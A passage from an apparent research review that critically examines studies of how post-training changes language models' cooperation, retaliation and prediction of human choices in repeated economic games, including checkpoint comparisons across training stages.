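Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that their written reasoning mentions fairness even in round 10. But Affonso also allows that they may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game. The results fit the second explanation well. Opus 4.6 mostly copied its partner's last move throughout the game, so if about 60% of its partners cooperated in round 9, copying them as though the game were not about to end would produce its 56.9% cooperation rate in round 10.

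Gemini 3 Pro's abrupt switch is easier to interpret, because it cooperated while its partner could still respond and stopped when its partner no longer could. The switch also lowers its score for cooperating after a partner's cooperation, from about 87% without the last round to 77.5% with it. Some of the apparent difference in reciprocity between Gemini and Claude therefore comes from how they treat the end of the game.

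A model's company doesn't reliably predict how it behaves in the last round. GPT-4.1 behaves much like Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperates far less than the newer Claude Opus 4.6.

### From company differences to training stages

Affonso concludes that a model's cooperativeness is "primarily a product of the training pipeline", because the company that made a model explains more of the variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. The supporting table gives an average for each company but doesn't compare the effect of company with the effects of those other factors. Company accounts for about 40% of the variance in the 25 models' cooperation rates, but sorting the same models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. With so few models, the difference could be chance.

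Models from the same company can also behave differently across experiments. 404 Media's *Gemini is strict and punitive while ChatGPT is catastrophically cooperative researchers say* describes a separate study in which Gemini readily punished a partner that betrayed it, which fits Affonso's results for Gemini 3. But ChatGPT was described as "catastrophically cooperative" in that study, while GPT-5 Nano, from the same company, was the least cooperative model Affonso tested.

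Even a reliable difference between companies' models would not isolate the effect of preference training, because the models differ in many other ways, including size and pretraining data. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano are different-sized models from the same generation, and they cooperated 53.7%, 38.5% and 15.1% of the time. Companies disclose little about their pretraining data.

Reasoning may also matter, though Affonso's evidence is mixed. Switching on reasoning barely changed the cooperation rates of Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8% without it, 39.3% with it) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5% and 26.5%). DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated somewhat more than V3 (36.6% compared with 31.0%). The first two comparisons show only the effect of reasoning before answering. They can't show the effect of reasoning training, because that training affects the model in both modes.

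Reinforcement learning other than preference training can change cooperation. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, rewarded a model for its own points in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it also became more selfish in other tests, including one where it divided money with someone who had no say. Developers reward models for many things besides pleasing a rater, and any of these rewards might incidentally change how a model plays games.

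The wording of the prompt can also affect how a model plays. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* gives an example in which GPT-4 played a single prisoner's dilemma that the prompt presented as a situation between friends. GPT-4 argued that it should cooperate because there would be no later chance to repair the friendship, whereas a selfish player would treat the lack of a later chance as a reason to defect. Affonso gave all the models the same neutral prompts, which makes the comparison fair, but the ranking might change with a different story.

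Preference tuning methods also differ. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* distinguishes classical RLHF, which relies on human ratings, from methods that use written principles. Affonso suspects that Anthropic's use of written principles makes the Claude models so consistent, but acknowledges that observational data can't establish the cause.

The results from the 25 models show that preference tuning does not reliably make models cooperative. Developers routinely apply some form of it to chat models, yet GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 1.5% of the time.

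Preference tuning could still have a large effect on each model. Suppose one base model cooperates 90% of the time and tuning lowers this to 70%, while another starts at 0.5% and tuning raises it to 1.5%. The finished models would look much like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano, and anyone comparing them would probably conclude that the first company's tuning had produced cooperation, when it had actually reduced it. Detecting this error would require testing each model before and after tuning.

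## Testing what pretraining retains by predicting human choices

A base model is hard to test as a player because it only continues text and has no settled way of playing as itself. Researchers can instead test how well it predicts people. They show the model a real person's game up to some decision, read the probability it gives each possible next move, and compare these probabilities with what the person did. The same test works after post-training, so it can show whether post-training made a model better or worse at predicting human reactions, including reactions to being cheated.

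### How the test works

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) describes a bargaining game in which Alice and Bob divide $1,000. Alice offers Bob $100. Bob can accept, or he can refuse and propose his own split, but each round of delay makes money worth 10% less to him.

Suppose a person is playing Bob. The model receives the rules, the offers and messages so far, and the opening of an answer that breaks off just where the decision belongs. If it gives "accept" a probability of 27% and "reject" 63%, the other 10% goes to words that aren't valid moves. Leaving those out, its predicted chance of acceptance is 27/90, or 30%. (These percentages are invented.)

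Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used language models to predict thousands of human decisions and scored each model by the correlation between its predictions and people's choices. A correlation of 1 is perfect, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means the model mostly predicted acceptance where people refused. The model writes no text, so random variation and missing answers can't distort the score.

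### Base models predict repeated games better

The experiment covered 120 pairs of open-weight models from 23 families. Each pair had a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. Shapira and colleagues call the post-trained models "aligned", which typically means SFT followed by preference tuning. The models predicted 10,050 human decisions in four kinds of game.

| Game | The person's choice | Decisions | Pairs where the base model did better | Pairs where the post-trained model did better |
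|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Accept or refuse a split of money | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Buy or don't buy on a seller's word, for 20 rounds | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Accept a price, refuse it or trade with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | Ten rounds each of the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same option, but each prefers a different one.

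Base models won 213 comparisons and lost 22. The 120 pairs and four games allowed 480 comparisons, but Shapira and colleagues excluded any comparison in which either model gave valid moves less than 80% of its probability, or both models' correlations were below 0.3. Without these exclusions, the base models still win clearly, 380 to 100, but the ratio is less than 4 to 1 instead of nearly 10 to 1.

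A count of wins also doesn't show how much better the winner was. In the matrix games, Qwen3-14B's correlation was 0.45 before post-training and 0.44 after, which counts as a full win for the base model. Qwen2.5-72B's fell further, from 0.51 to 0.34. Correlations fell much more in bargaining, from 0.42 to 0.08 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.39 to −0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median gap was 0.36 in bargaining but only 0.11 in the matrix games, which include the prisoner's dilemma. Even the best base models were mediocre predictors, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in people's choices.

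Shapira and colleagues calculate that a count this lopsided would arise by chance less than once in 10⁴⁰ times. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but 97 of the 235 involve Qwen models, and every model predicted the same people's choices. A few pairs also aren't strictly the same model before and after training (one matches SeaLLM-7B-v2 with version 2.5). The true probability must be far higher. But base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, so the result doesn't depend on one developer.

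### Prompt formats and personas

Chat models normally receive text with markers that separate the instructions, the user's words and the model's replies. The main comparison gave each model its usual format, so the format might have caused the difference. Base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both models received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, which the base models had never trained on.

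A chat model might also take the prompt as a request for its own decision. *BehaviorBench* (2026) separates predicting what a particular person will do from choosing on the model's own behalf to reach a goal. Shapira and colleagues tested for this confusion by telling the models to predict what a participant had decided. Base models beat chat models by 105 to 3 with this instruction, and by 92 to 5 when the prompt described the model as an outside observer. If the chat models were confusing the two tasks, a plain instruction didn't correct it.

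The researchers also tried several personas in bargaining and negotiation. Base models won 101 comparisons to 5 without a persona, 100 to 6 with a selfish persona, 102 to 4 with an emotional persona that went by "gut feeling", and 98 to 4 with a persona that valued fairness.

The post-trained model did not catch up with the base model at predicting human choices when both received a selfish or emotional persona. This is weak evidence against the claim that personas release behaviour from pretraining, because the persona could have improved both models equally. A post-trained model whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.3 would still lose to a base model at 0.4, and the count of wins would not show the improvement. The selfish persona was also closer to a goal instruction, since it told the model to maximise personal gain. None of the personas was vengeful, and Shapira and colleagues didn't test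 any of them in the prisoner's dilemma.

### First rounds, one-shot games and lotteries

The base models' advantage depends on having earlier rounds to read. In the first round, post-trained models did better in bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23), although only the bargaining result is clearly more than chance. From the second round on, base models did better in bargaining (82 to 4), negotiation (56 to 1) and persuasion (31 to 8).

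The pattern looks similar in the prisoner's dilemma. Post-trained models led base models 20 to 12 in rounds 1 to 3, though that lead could be due to chance. Base models then won 93 to 23 in rounds 4 to 7 and 92 to 27 in rounds 8 to 10.

Shapira and colleagues also tested 2,416 single-round games in which people had made about 93,000 decisions. Post-trained models predicted these decisions better in 57 comparisons and base models in 14. Post-trained models also did better in all twelve types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. The proposed explanation is that people in these games stay fairly close to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Equilibrium play had a correlation of 0.62 with people's choices. Its average correlation was 0.41 with post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 with base models' predictions.

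The one-shot reversal deserves little weight until someone explains an inconsistency in the paper. Its appendix lists the correlation between each model's predictions and people's choices in these one-round games, and none is above 0.16 for either kind of model. The rule that at least one model in a pair must reach 0.3 should have excluded every pair, but the paper counts 71 as valid. Either the rule wasn't applied here or the listed correlations come from a different calculation.

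The lottery result is more reliable. Post-trained models won by 62 to 28 at predicting how people choose between two gambles, and many of the correlations were between 0.5 and 0.8. This makes it unlikely that post-training simply erased what the models knew about people.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes a model towards what people ought to do and away from what they actually do. They argue that the two are similar in simple decisions but differ more once players have a history. Even in the first round of bargaining, though, a person can face an insulting offer and refuse it. If post-training had removed what the model learned about that reaction, post-trained models should have predicted round 1 choices worse than base models did, but they predicted them better.

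### A wider range of experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a much larger collection, Psych-201. It holds transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. The collection includes the repeated games that people played against GPT-4 and a game with a shared pot, but most of it covers other topics, such as memory, word recognition, learning and risk.

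The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual response, so lower is better. A probability of 50% scores 0.69, and 10% scores 2.3. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference in average scores between a base model and its post-trained version, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

Base models predicted human choices better in almost every direct comparison, across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The average effects were small, at 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. Preference tuning is unlikely to be the only cause, because training for reasoning mostly rewards correct answers rather than agreeable ones.

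The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-following models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models kept getting better at predicting human choices over the same period, so the gap widened because of what developers do after pretraining.

Overconfidence alone does not explain the post-trained models' worse scores. These models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, and this scoring method penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but that should not change how often their top guess matches people's choices. Binz and colleagues checked the experiments with a fixed set of options and found that the top guesses matched less often than before post-training.

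Whether further training makes a model worse at predicting human choices depends on what the training teaches. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model that researchers had fine-tuned on records of human choices from an earlier version of the collection. The fine-tuning improved its predictions on tasks it had never seen, with an effect of 0.28.

Adding an interview-style description of each participant (age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results) changed the score by between −0.02 and 0.02, which is practically nothing. The description is of a real person and doesn't give the model a character to play, so the result can't show what a vengeful persona would do. It does suggest that describing a person does little to help a model predict their choices.

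Binz and colleagues found that post-training made models worse at predicting people's choices in every domain, including risky choices, but in Shapira and colleagues' study, post-trained models were better at predicting choices between lotteries. The most likely reason is that a Psych-201 transcript includes all of the person's earlier choices in that session, whereas each lottery was presented separately. Base models may be especially good at picking up someone's habits from their earlier answers. The scoring could also matter, because a correlation penalizes overconfidence less.

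### How preference tuning can make retaliation rare

Shapira and colleagues explain the loss through the mathematics of preference tuning, using a result that they credit to Tomasz Korbak and co-workers. RLHF usually aims for a high reward while penalising the model for moving away from where it started. Write π₀(*a*) for the starting model's probability of giving answer *a*, π(*a*) for the tuned model's probability, and *r*(*a*) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise the tuned model's average value of

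*r*(*a*) − β log(π(*a*)/π₀(*a*)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. This requires the expression to have the same value for every answer, and rearranging it gives

π(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/β).

Suppose a partner cheats a starting model, which then retaliates 60% of the time and cooperates 40% of the time. Retaliation scores 1 point lower than cooperation, and β is 0.5. The weight for retaliation is 0.6 × exp(−2), or about 0.08, and the weight for cooperation stays at 0.4. Retaliation's share of the total is 0.08/0.48, or about 17%.

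A weaker penalty lets the model change more, so retaliation would fall to about 1 in 15,000 with β at 0.1 but only to 36% with β at 1. The rate never reaches zero, so a persona prompt could in principle make retaliation common again.

According to the formula, a blanket penalty on defection would reduce retaliation without changing which situations make the model more likely to defect. Say the starting model defects 60% of the time after its partner defects and 10% of the time after its partner cooperates. The same penalty lowers these rates to 17% and 1.5%, so the difference between them, which is the measure of retaliation, shrinks from 50 percentage points to about 15. The model's predictions should still rise and fall roughly in step with people's behaviour, because the order of the situations is unchanged.

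For Llama 3.1 70B in bargaining, however, the correlation changed sign. A blanket penalty on refusing offers would be very unlikely to cause this, so post-training must have changed which offers the model predicts people will refuse, not just how often it predicts a refusal.

The formula can accommodate this, because the reward for an answer can depend on the situation. But then some set of rewards would make the formula true whatever a model does before and after tuning, as long as no probability starts or ends at zero. The prediction results therefore don't confirm it. Testing it would require measuring whether rewards are lower for retaliation than for forgiveness, which Shapira and colleagues didn't do. The formula also leaves out SFT, which comes first and could have caused part of the change.

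### Did post-training suppress retaliation?

Shapira and colleagues argue that raters don't approve of bluffing and retaliation, so tuning suppresses them, and the model then fails to predict people who bluff and retaliate. This is plausible, but their scores cover every choice, and many choices have nothing to do with retaliation. Only 1,950 of the 10,050 decisions come from the prisoner's dilemma. In bargaining, a refusal may just be haggling. In the sample game from *GLEE*, Bob turns down Alice's offer of $100 and proposes an even split, which she accepts. His $500 is worth $450 to him after the delay, so he gained by refusing, whether or not he resented the first offer.

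As *GLEE* describes the persuasion game, the seller always knows the product's quality, and the conditions differ in whether the seller also knows how much a good product is worth to the buyer. If that description is right, the game can't show whether base models have a larger advantage when buyers have something to retaliate for. Base models won by 29 to 2 when the seller reportedly knew the quality, but only by 32 to 14 when the seller reportedly didn't. That difference would seem to bear on retaliation if the seller's knowledge of quality did vary, because a bad sale would be a lie in the first case and an accident in the second.

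Another difficulty is that all the opponents were language models. People in the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games played against Gemini 1.5 Flash without knowing it. Akata and colleagues told people in the matrix games that their opponent might be a person or a program, but it was always GPT-4.

This matters a great deal in the prisoner's dilemma because GPT-4 rarely cooperated again after a single defection. Few people would have met a partner who defected once and then cooperated again, so the records contain little evidence about forgiveness. Once GPT-4 was defecting every round, a person who also defected may have done so out of anger or to avoid a score of zero.

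Players in such games also quickly settle into repeating their moves. A model could predict the later rounds well by continuing this pattern, without having learned anything about retaliation. Pretraining teaches models to continue patterns, and in the prisoner's dilemma the base models' advantage only appears from round 4. But this can't explain all the results, because an acceptance ends the bargaining game, so everyone still deciding has refused every offer so far and their own moves contain no variation to copy. Still, the papers would be more convincing if they compared the models with a simple rule that predicts a repeat of the person's last move.

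A more direct test would sort the prisoner's dilemma decisions by what happened in the previous round, then compare people's rate of cooperation in each case with the rate that each model predicts. If tuning suppresses retaliation, post-trained models should overestimate cooperation mainly after the partner has defected. If they are wrong by as much after the partner has cooperated, the problem is more general. The test would need no new participants, because Akata and colleagues have published the records of their games and the weights of all 240 models compared are open.

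Even a clear result on prediction wouldn't show how a model plays, because a model may not act on its predictions. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play Battle of the Sexes with a partner that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from round 5, or from round 3 when the prompt made it an observer of someone else's game. But as a player, it kept choosing its preferred option and missed the points it could have earned by taking turns.

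A model could also be poor at predicting retaliation but retaliate readily itself. Most of the chat models that Affonso tested retaliate, so even if post-training makes models underestimate how often people retaliate, it evidently hasn't stopped the models from doing so. Finding out whether it makes them retaliate less requires looking at how they play, which *Coopshift* does by comparing checkpoints.

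## Comparing checkpoints of one model as they play

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulated international conflicts. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat had been tuned with RLHF, while GPT-4-Base had only been pretrained. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran fictional countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack.

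About 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear strikes, compared with at most about 0.2% for any tuned model. In a policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the same researchers took this as a sign of how important fine-tuning is.

The nuclear strikes are weak evidence of aggression, though. A model choosing at random would pick each action 3.7% of the time, so it would also launch far more nuclear strikes than the tuned models did. GPT-4-Base justified one attack by saying "We have it! Let's use it," which doesn't sound like revenge. It also launched nuclear strikes at about the same rate whether or not the simulation opened with an invasion, although only one of the eight countries was invaded.

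GPT-3.5's average escalation score was slightly higher than GPT-4-Base's in all three scenarios (20.9 versus 19.1 in the scenario with no opening attack). The score adds up points for hostile actions, and GPT-3.5 took about twice as many actions as GPT-4-Base, though they were milder.

The experiment can't show which training stage retaliation comes from. To save space, the researchers left the list of past actions out of GPT-4-Base's prompt and included only a summary of their consequences. GPT-4 also had instruction tuning as well as RLHF, so differences between the two models can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

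### Longer records and the memory curse

*The Memory Curse* (May 2026) tested how the amount of visible history changes cooperation in seven finished models. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with history limits ranging from 0 to 80. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and the traveler's dilemma.

In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it into a pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. If the claims match, both players get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower claim, with a 2-point bonus for the player who made it and a 2-point penalty for the other, so each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other.

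In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, the model cooperated less as it saw more past rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw 80. But only two of the 18 declines were in that game. The other five models almost always cooperated there when they saw any history, so their records contained almost no defections to retaliate against.

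The decline could come from the length of the prompt or from its content. The researchers kept 80 rounds in the trust game's prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the content matters. But the invented rounds changed both players' moves, so the models may have been responding to a more cooperative partner or just continuing the pattern in the prompt. Changing only the partner's moves would distinguish these explanations.

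In the models' written reasoning, words such as "trust" and "sustain" were rarer with long records than with short ones, while words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as common. This is only a word count, but it suggests that the models planned for cooperation less, not that they became more suspicious.

Asking the models to reason before answering also changed how they played, though not always in the same direction. With 80 visible rounds of the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 7% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% of the time when it answered immediately. In the public goods game, Gemma 3 12B contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and 0% without it.

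The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game, and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

The examples were selected for their reasoning, but 98% of them also ended in cooperation. In the prompts printed in the paper, the label A0 means cooperation in every game except the traveler's dilemma, so Mistral could have simply learned to answer A0 in the other games. The traveler's dilemma result is more convincing, because A0 is the lowest claim there and the cooperative answer is A3.

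The fine-tuned model may still be exploitable. Its only reported games are against copies of itself, and a model that cooperates in every round of those games could be strategically patient or could cooperate with anyone. The experiment does show that supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can transform how a model plays with a long record.

### Seven lineages at three stages

Many of the same researchers then looked for the memory curse at different stages of training. In *Coopshift* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues tested seven lineages of open-weight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested three models from each lineage, the base model, the model after SFT, and the model after further tuning, which the paper calls "aligned". The further tuning was DPO in four lineages and RLHF in two. In the seventh, DeepSeekMath, it was reinforcement learning for mathematics,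 not preference tuning.

Copies of each checkpoint played each other for 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last 40. The seven games included the traveler's dilemma and six games with two options per player:

- In the public goods game, three or five players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot.
- In the donation game, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, each player can pay a cost to give a benefit to each of the others.
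- In the common-pool game, players take a little or a lot from a shared resource.
- In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player pays a cost.
- In the assurance game, players join a project that pays off only if enough others join.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money, and two trustees decide whether to return some of it.

The table shows how cooperation changed, in percentage points, when models saw 40 rounds instead of two. The figures average the six two-option games.

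| Lineage | Base | After SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| InternLM2 | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| Tülu 3 | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Zephyr | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| Average | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

A longer record lowered cooperation in every post-trained model. In six of the seven lineages, it lowered cooperation more after post-training than before.

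On average, SFT added 6.9 points to the decline and the later tuning added another 2.8. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only seven lineages. The means and standard deviations that Liu and colleagues report give a 95% interval of about −13.7 to −0.2 for the SFT step, which barely excludes zero, and about −6.9 to +1.2 for the later step.

It is also uncertain whether SFT generally matters more than the later tuning. Most of the difference between the two averages comes from OLMo and SmolLM2. In Tülu the two steps had nearly equal effects, and in Nemotron the later step had a larger effect.

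### Base models that barely respond to the game

Post-trained models also cooperated less overall. With 40 visible rounds of the donation game, base models cooperated 54% of the time on average, SFT models 14%, and aligned models 10%. Aligned models also cooperated less than base models in the other five two-option games. The exception was the traveler's dilemma, where post-trained models cooperated more by making higher claims.

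This appears to contradict the belief that post-training makes models cooperative. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of one model's internal workings, also found a stronger tendency to cooperate in base Llama 3 8B than in its tuned version.

But the lineages behind these averages differ greatly. The next table gives the percentage of cooperative moves with 40 visible rounds, averaged over all payoffs.

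| Lineage | Public goods: base | SFT | Aligned | Donation game: base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 10 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| SmolLM2 | 100 | 38 | 36 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99 | 36 | 4 | 96 | 9 | 4 |
| InternLM2 | 37 | 39 | 46 | 42 | 31 | 35 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16 | 53 | 41 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Tülu 3 | 98 | 38 | 30 | 89 | 14 | 6 |
| Zephyr | 48 | 54 | 89 | 48 | 27 | 15 |

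In the public goods game, aligned models contributed less on average than their base models. This drop comes entirely from SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu, whose base models almost always contributed. In the other four lineages, the aligned model contributed more than its base model.

The near-perfect cooperation of those three base models probably isn't strategic. SmolLM2's base model cooperated at least 99% of the time in the public goods, donation, common-pool, volunteer's and assurance games, whatever the payoffs, but its claims in the traveler's dilemma were close to the lowest allowed. A model that always chose the first option would produce this pattern if the options were ordered as in *The Memory Curse*, where the first option is cooperation in the two-option games and the lowest claim in the traveler's dilemma. *Coopshift* reuses part of that paper's experimental framework, so it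 may well use the same order.

Liu and colleagues also changed the payoffs to make cooperation less attractive. In the public goods game, they cut each player's return on a contributed point from 0.8 to 0.4. Contributions then fell by about 3 percentage points in base models, 10 in models after SFT and 11 in aligned models. In the assurance game, the corresponding falls were 0, 8 and 12 points.

A base model that hardly responds to the payoffs may also hardly respond to its partners' moves. It would then keep cooperating after a defection, but calling this forgiveness would be misleading, because it would have cooperated after any other move too.

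OLMo's and Nemotron's base models did respond to payoffs. As the payoff for volunteering fell, their volunteering rates dropped by 49 and 16 percentage points. In the donation game, they cooperated only 2% and 1% of the time, so post-training could hardly reduce their cooperation further. Yet the memory curse grew after post-training in both lineages, so base models' failure to respond to payoffs can't fully explain that result.

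How the game is described also affects how often a model cooperates. In a three-player public goods game with a return of 0.5, a player who contributes loses half a point and gives each of the others half a point. One version of the donation game has the same ratio of cost to benefit. The aligned Zephyr model cooperated about 90% of the time in the public goods game and 14% in that version of the donation game, although the public goods figure also includes five-player games. Feedback between the copies may have magnified a small difference in how the model responded to each description.

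### What preference tuning adds after SFT

Preference tuning had no consistent effect on cooperation. In the public goods game, DPO raised Zephyr's rate from 54% to 89%, while RLHF lowered Nemotron's from 53% to 41%.

Preference tuning can also look better in a single round than in a long game. In a one-round public goods game, aligned models contributed more often than SFT models, by 8.6 percentage points on average. Over 40 visible rounds, they contributed slightly less often. In the volunteer's dilemma, aligned models led by 2.7 points in one round but trailed by 7.3 in repeated play, and all seven lineages shifted in the same direction. The other games had no such consistent shift. Still, a one-round experiment like Brookins and DeBacker's could give too favourable a picture of how preference tuning affects a long relationship.

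Nemotron's developer released checkpoints from seven stages of training, which allows a closer comparison. The table gives cooperation rates over the six two-option games, and the last column shows how many percentage points the rate changes when the number of visible rounds increases from two to 40.

| Stage | One-round games | 2 rounds visible | 40 rounds visible | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
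| Base | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% | −6.4 |
| SFT | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% | −10.6 |
| RLHF | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% | −19.9 |
| Instruction-following RL | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% | −11.7 |
| Mathematics RL | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% | −11.6 |
| Coding RL | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% | −7.5 |
| Software-engineering RL | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% | −10.4 |

RLHF made Nemotron more cooperative in one-round games and slightly more so with two visible rounds, but less cooperative with 40. The next stage, reinforcement learning that rewards a model for obeying explicit instructions, raised cooperation in all three settings and reduced the decline to roughly its size after SFT. This might be because the prompt sets long-run points as the goal, and a model that follows instructions more closely would give that goal more weight. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

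The main comparison between lineages uses Nemotron's RLHF checkpoint, where the decline was largest. When shown 40 rounds, Nemotron at the end of training cooperated about as often as its base model. A single checkpoint therefore can't represent the effect of all the training after the base model.

Released checkpoints also differ in their training data, so it is hard to isolate the effect of each method. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues avoided this problem in *Value Drifts* (2025) by training Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models themselves. They measured the models' stances on topics such as immigration, not their play in games.

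Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, barely changed that share but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

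Preference tuning on a standard dataset usually changed stances less, with some exceptions. For example, SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

Bhatia and colleagues say the changes were generally small because the preferred and rejected answers were similar and often took the same stance. When they built pairs of answers with different values, preference tuning could change the model's stances.

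Likewise, if the preferred and rejected answers are equally forgiving, preference tuning should not directly make forgiveness more or less likely. Ordinary preference data probably contain few answers about partners who cheat, so the inconsistent results in *Coopshift* aren't surprising. They provide little evidence about what would happen if raters regularly chose between forgiving a partner and retaliating.

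### Why self-play cannot measure forgiveness

Two different changes in a model can reduce cooperation in self-play by the same amount. Suppose the model cooperates with probability *p* after its partner cooperates and *q* after its partner defects. In the long run, two copies cooperate in a fraction *x* of rounds, where *x* = *px* + *q*(1 − *x*), which gives

*x* = *q* / (1 − *p* + *q*).

If *p* is 97% and *q* is 10%, the copies cooperate 77% of the time. If *q* falls to 5%, so that the model forgives half as many defections, cooperation falls to 62.5%. But it also falls to 62.5% if *q* stays at 10% and *p* drops to 94%, which means that the model defects twice as often after its partner cooperates. (These probabilities are invented.)

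The two-option games in *Coopshift* add another complication because they all have at least three players. A player who stops contributing after one partner defects also hurts the partner who cooperated. The model can't retaliate against the defector alone, so both forgiving and vengeful models may have reason to act differently than they would with a single partner.

### Giving every checkpoint the same record

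To test the checkpoints on identical records, Liu and colleagues wrote seven patterns of past play and showed each checkpoint the last 2, 10 or 40 rounds of each pattern, or no record.

Two comparisons between these patterns would be especially useful:

- **Retaliation:** In one pattern everyone cooperates, and in another only the model being tested does. The difference in its next move would measure its response to its partners' defections.
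- **Forgiveness:** In another pattern, nobody cooperates for 20 rounds and then everyone cooperates for 20. Comparing this with 40 rounds of cooperation would show whether the model still responds to the old defections.

Liu and colleagues collected the closest measure of retaliation at every stage, including the base models, but did not publish it separately. The paper and its appendices report only averages over all the patterns and record lengths.

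Models were told either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. In the common-pool game, the likely future round made restraint more common by an average of 6 points in base models, 14 after SFT and 25 in aligned models. In the donation game, the average changes were −1, +6 and +4 points. Post-training may make models more sensitive to future rounds in some games, but this is not a general pattern.

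Models also cooperated much more with the scripted records than in self-play. In the donation game, cooperation averaged 64% across the three stages when models were told another round was likely, compared with about 26% in self-play with 40 visible rounds. The scripts may have contained more cooperation than the records the copies produced in self-play. The scripted test also didn't ask for written reasoning, which could have affected the result.

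A second test used real records from earlier public goods games. Liu and colleagues asked SFT and aligned models for a decision, either showing both the same records or hiding them. The test included no base models, so it can isolate only the effect of tuning after SFT.

When the game was likely to continue, seeing the records lowered the contribution rate by 16 points in SFT models (from 58% to 42%) and by 22 points in aligned models (from 63% to 41%). This resembles the result for Nemotron, where RLHF raised cooperation in one-round games but made it fall more with a long record. However, the two drops differ by only 6 points, and the lineages vary too much to be confident in that difference.

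When the prompt said that the current round was the last, the records lowered contributions by 16 points in SFT models and 12 in aligned models. But the effects varied so widely between lineages that neither average is clearly different from zero. If the effects are real, the models weren't withholding contributions just to improve their partners' later behaviour. They could have been retaliating, or continuing the pattern in the records.

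### Why good predictors may be poor retaliators

Shapira and colleagues found that base models predict people's moves in repeated games better than post-trained models do, and suggested that tuning suppresses retaliation. In *Coopshift*, however, a longer record reduces cooperation more in post-trained models than in base models.

These results are compatible if base models mainly continue patterns, which would help them predict people who repeat their own habits. Copies of a base model playing each other would also continue the habits in the record, so copies that cooperate half the time may keep doing so however much of the record they see. Zephyr's base model fits this description. It cooperated 48% of the time in both the public goods game and the donation game, and changing the history limit had almost no effect.

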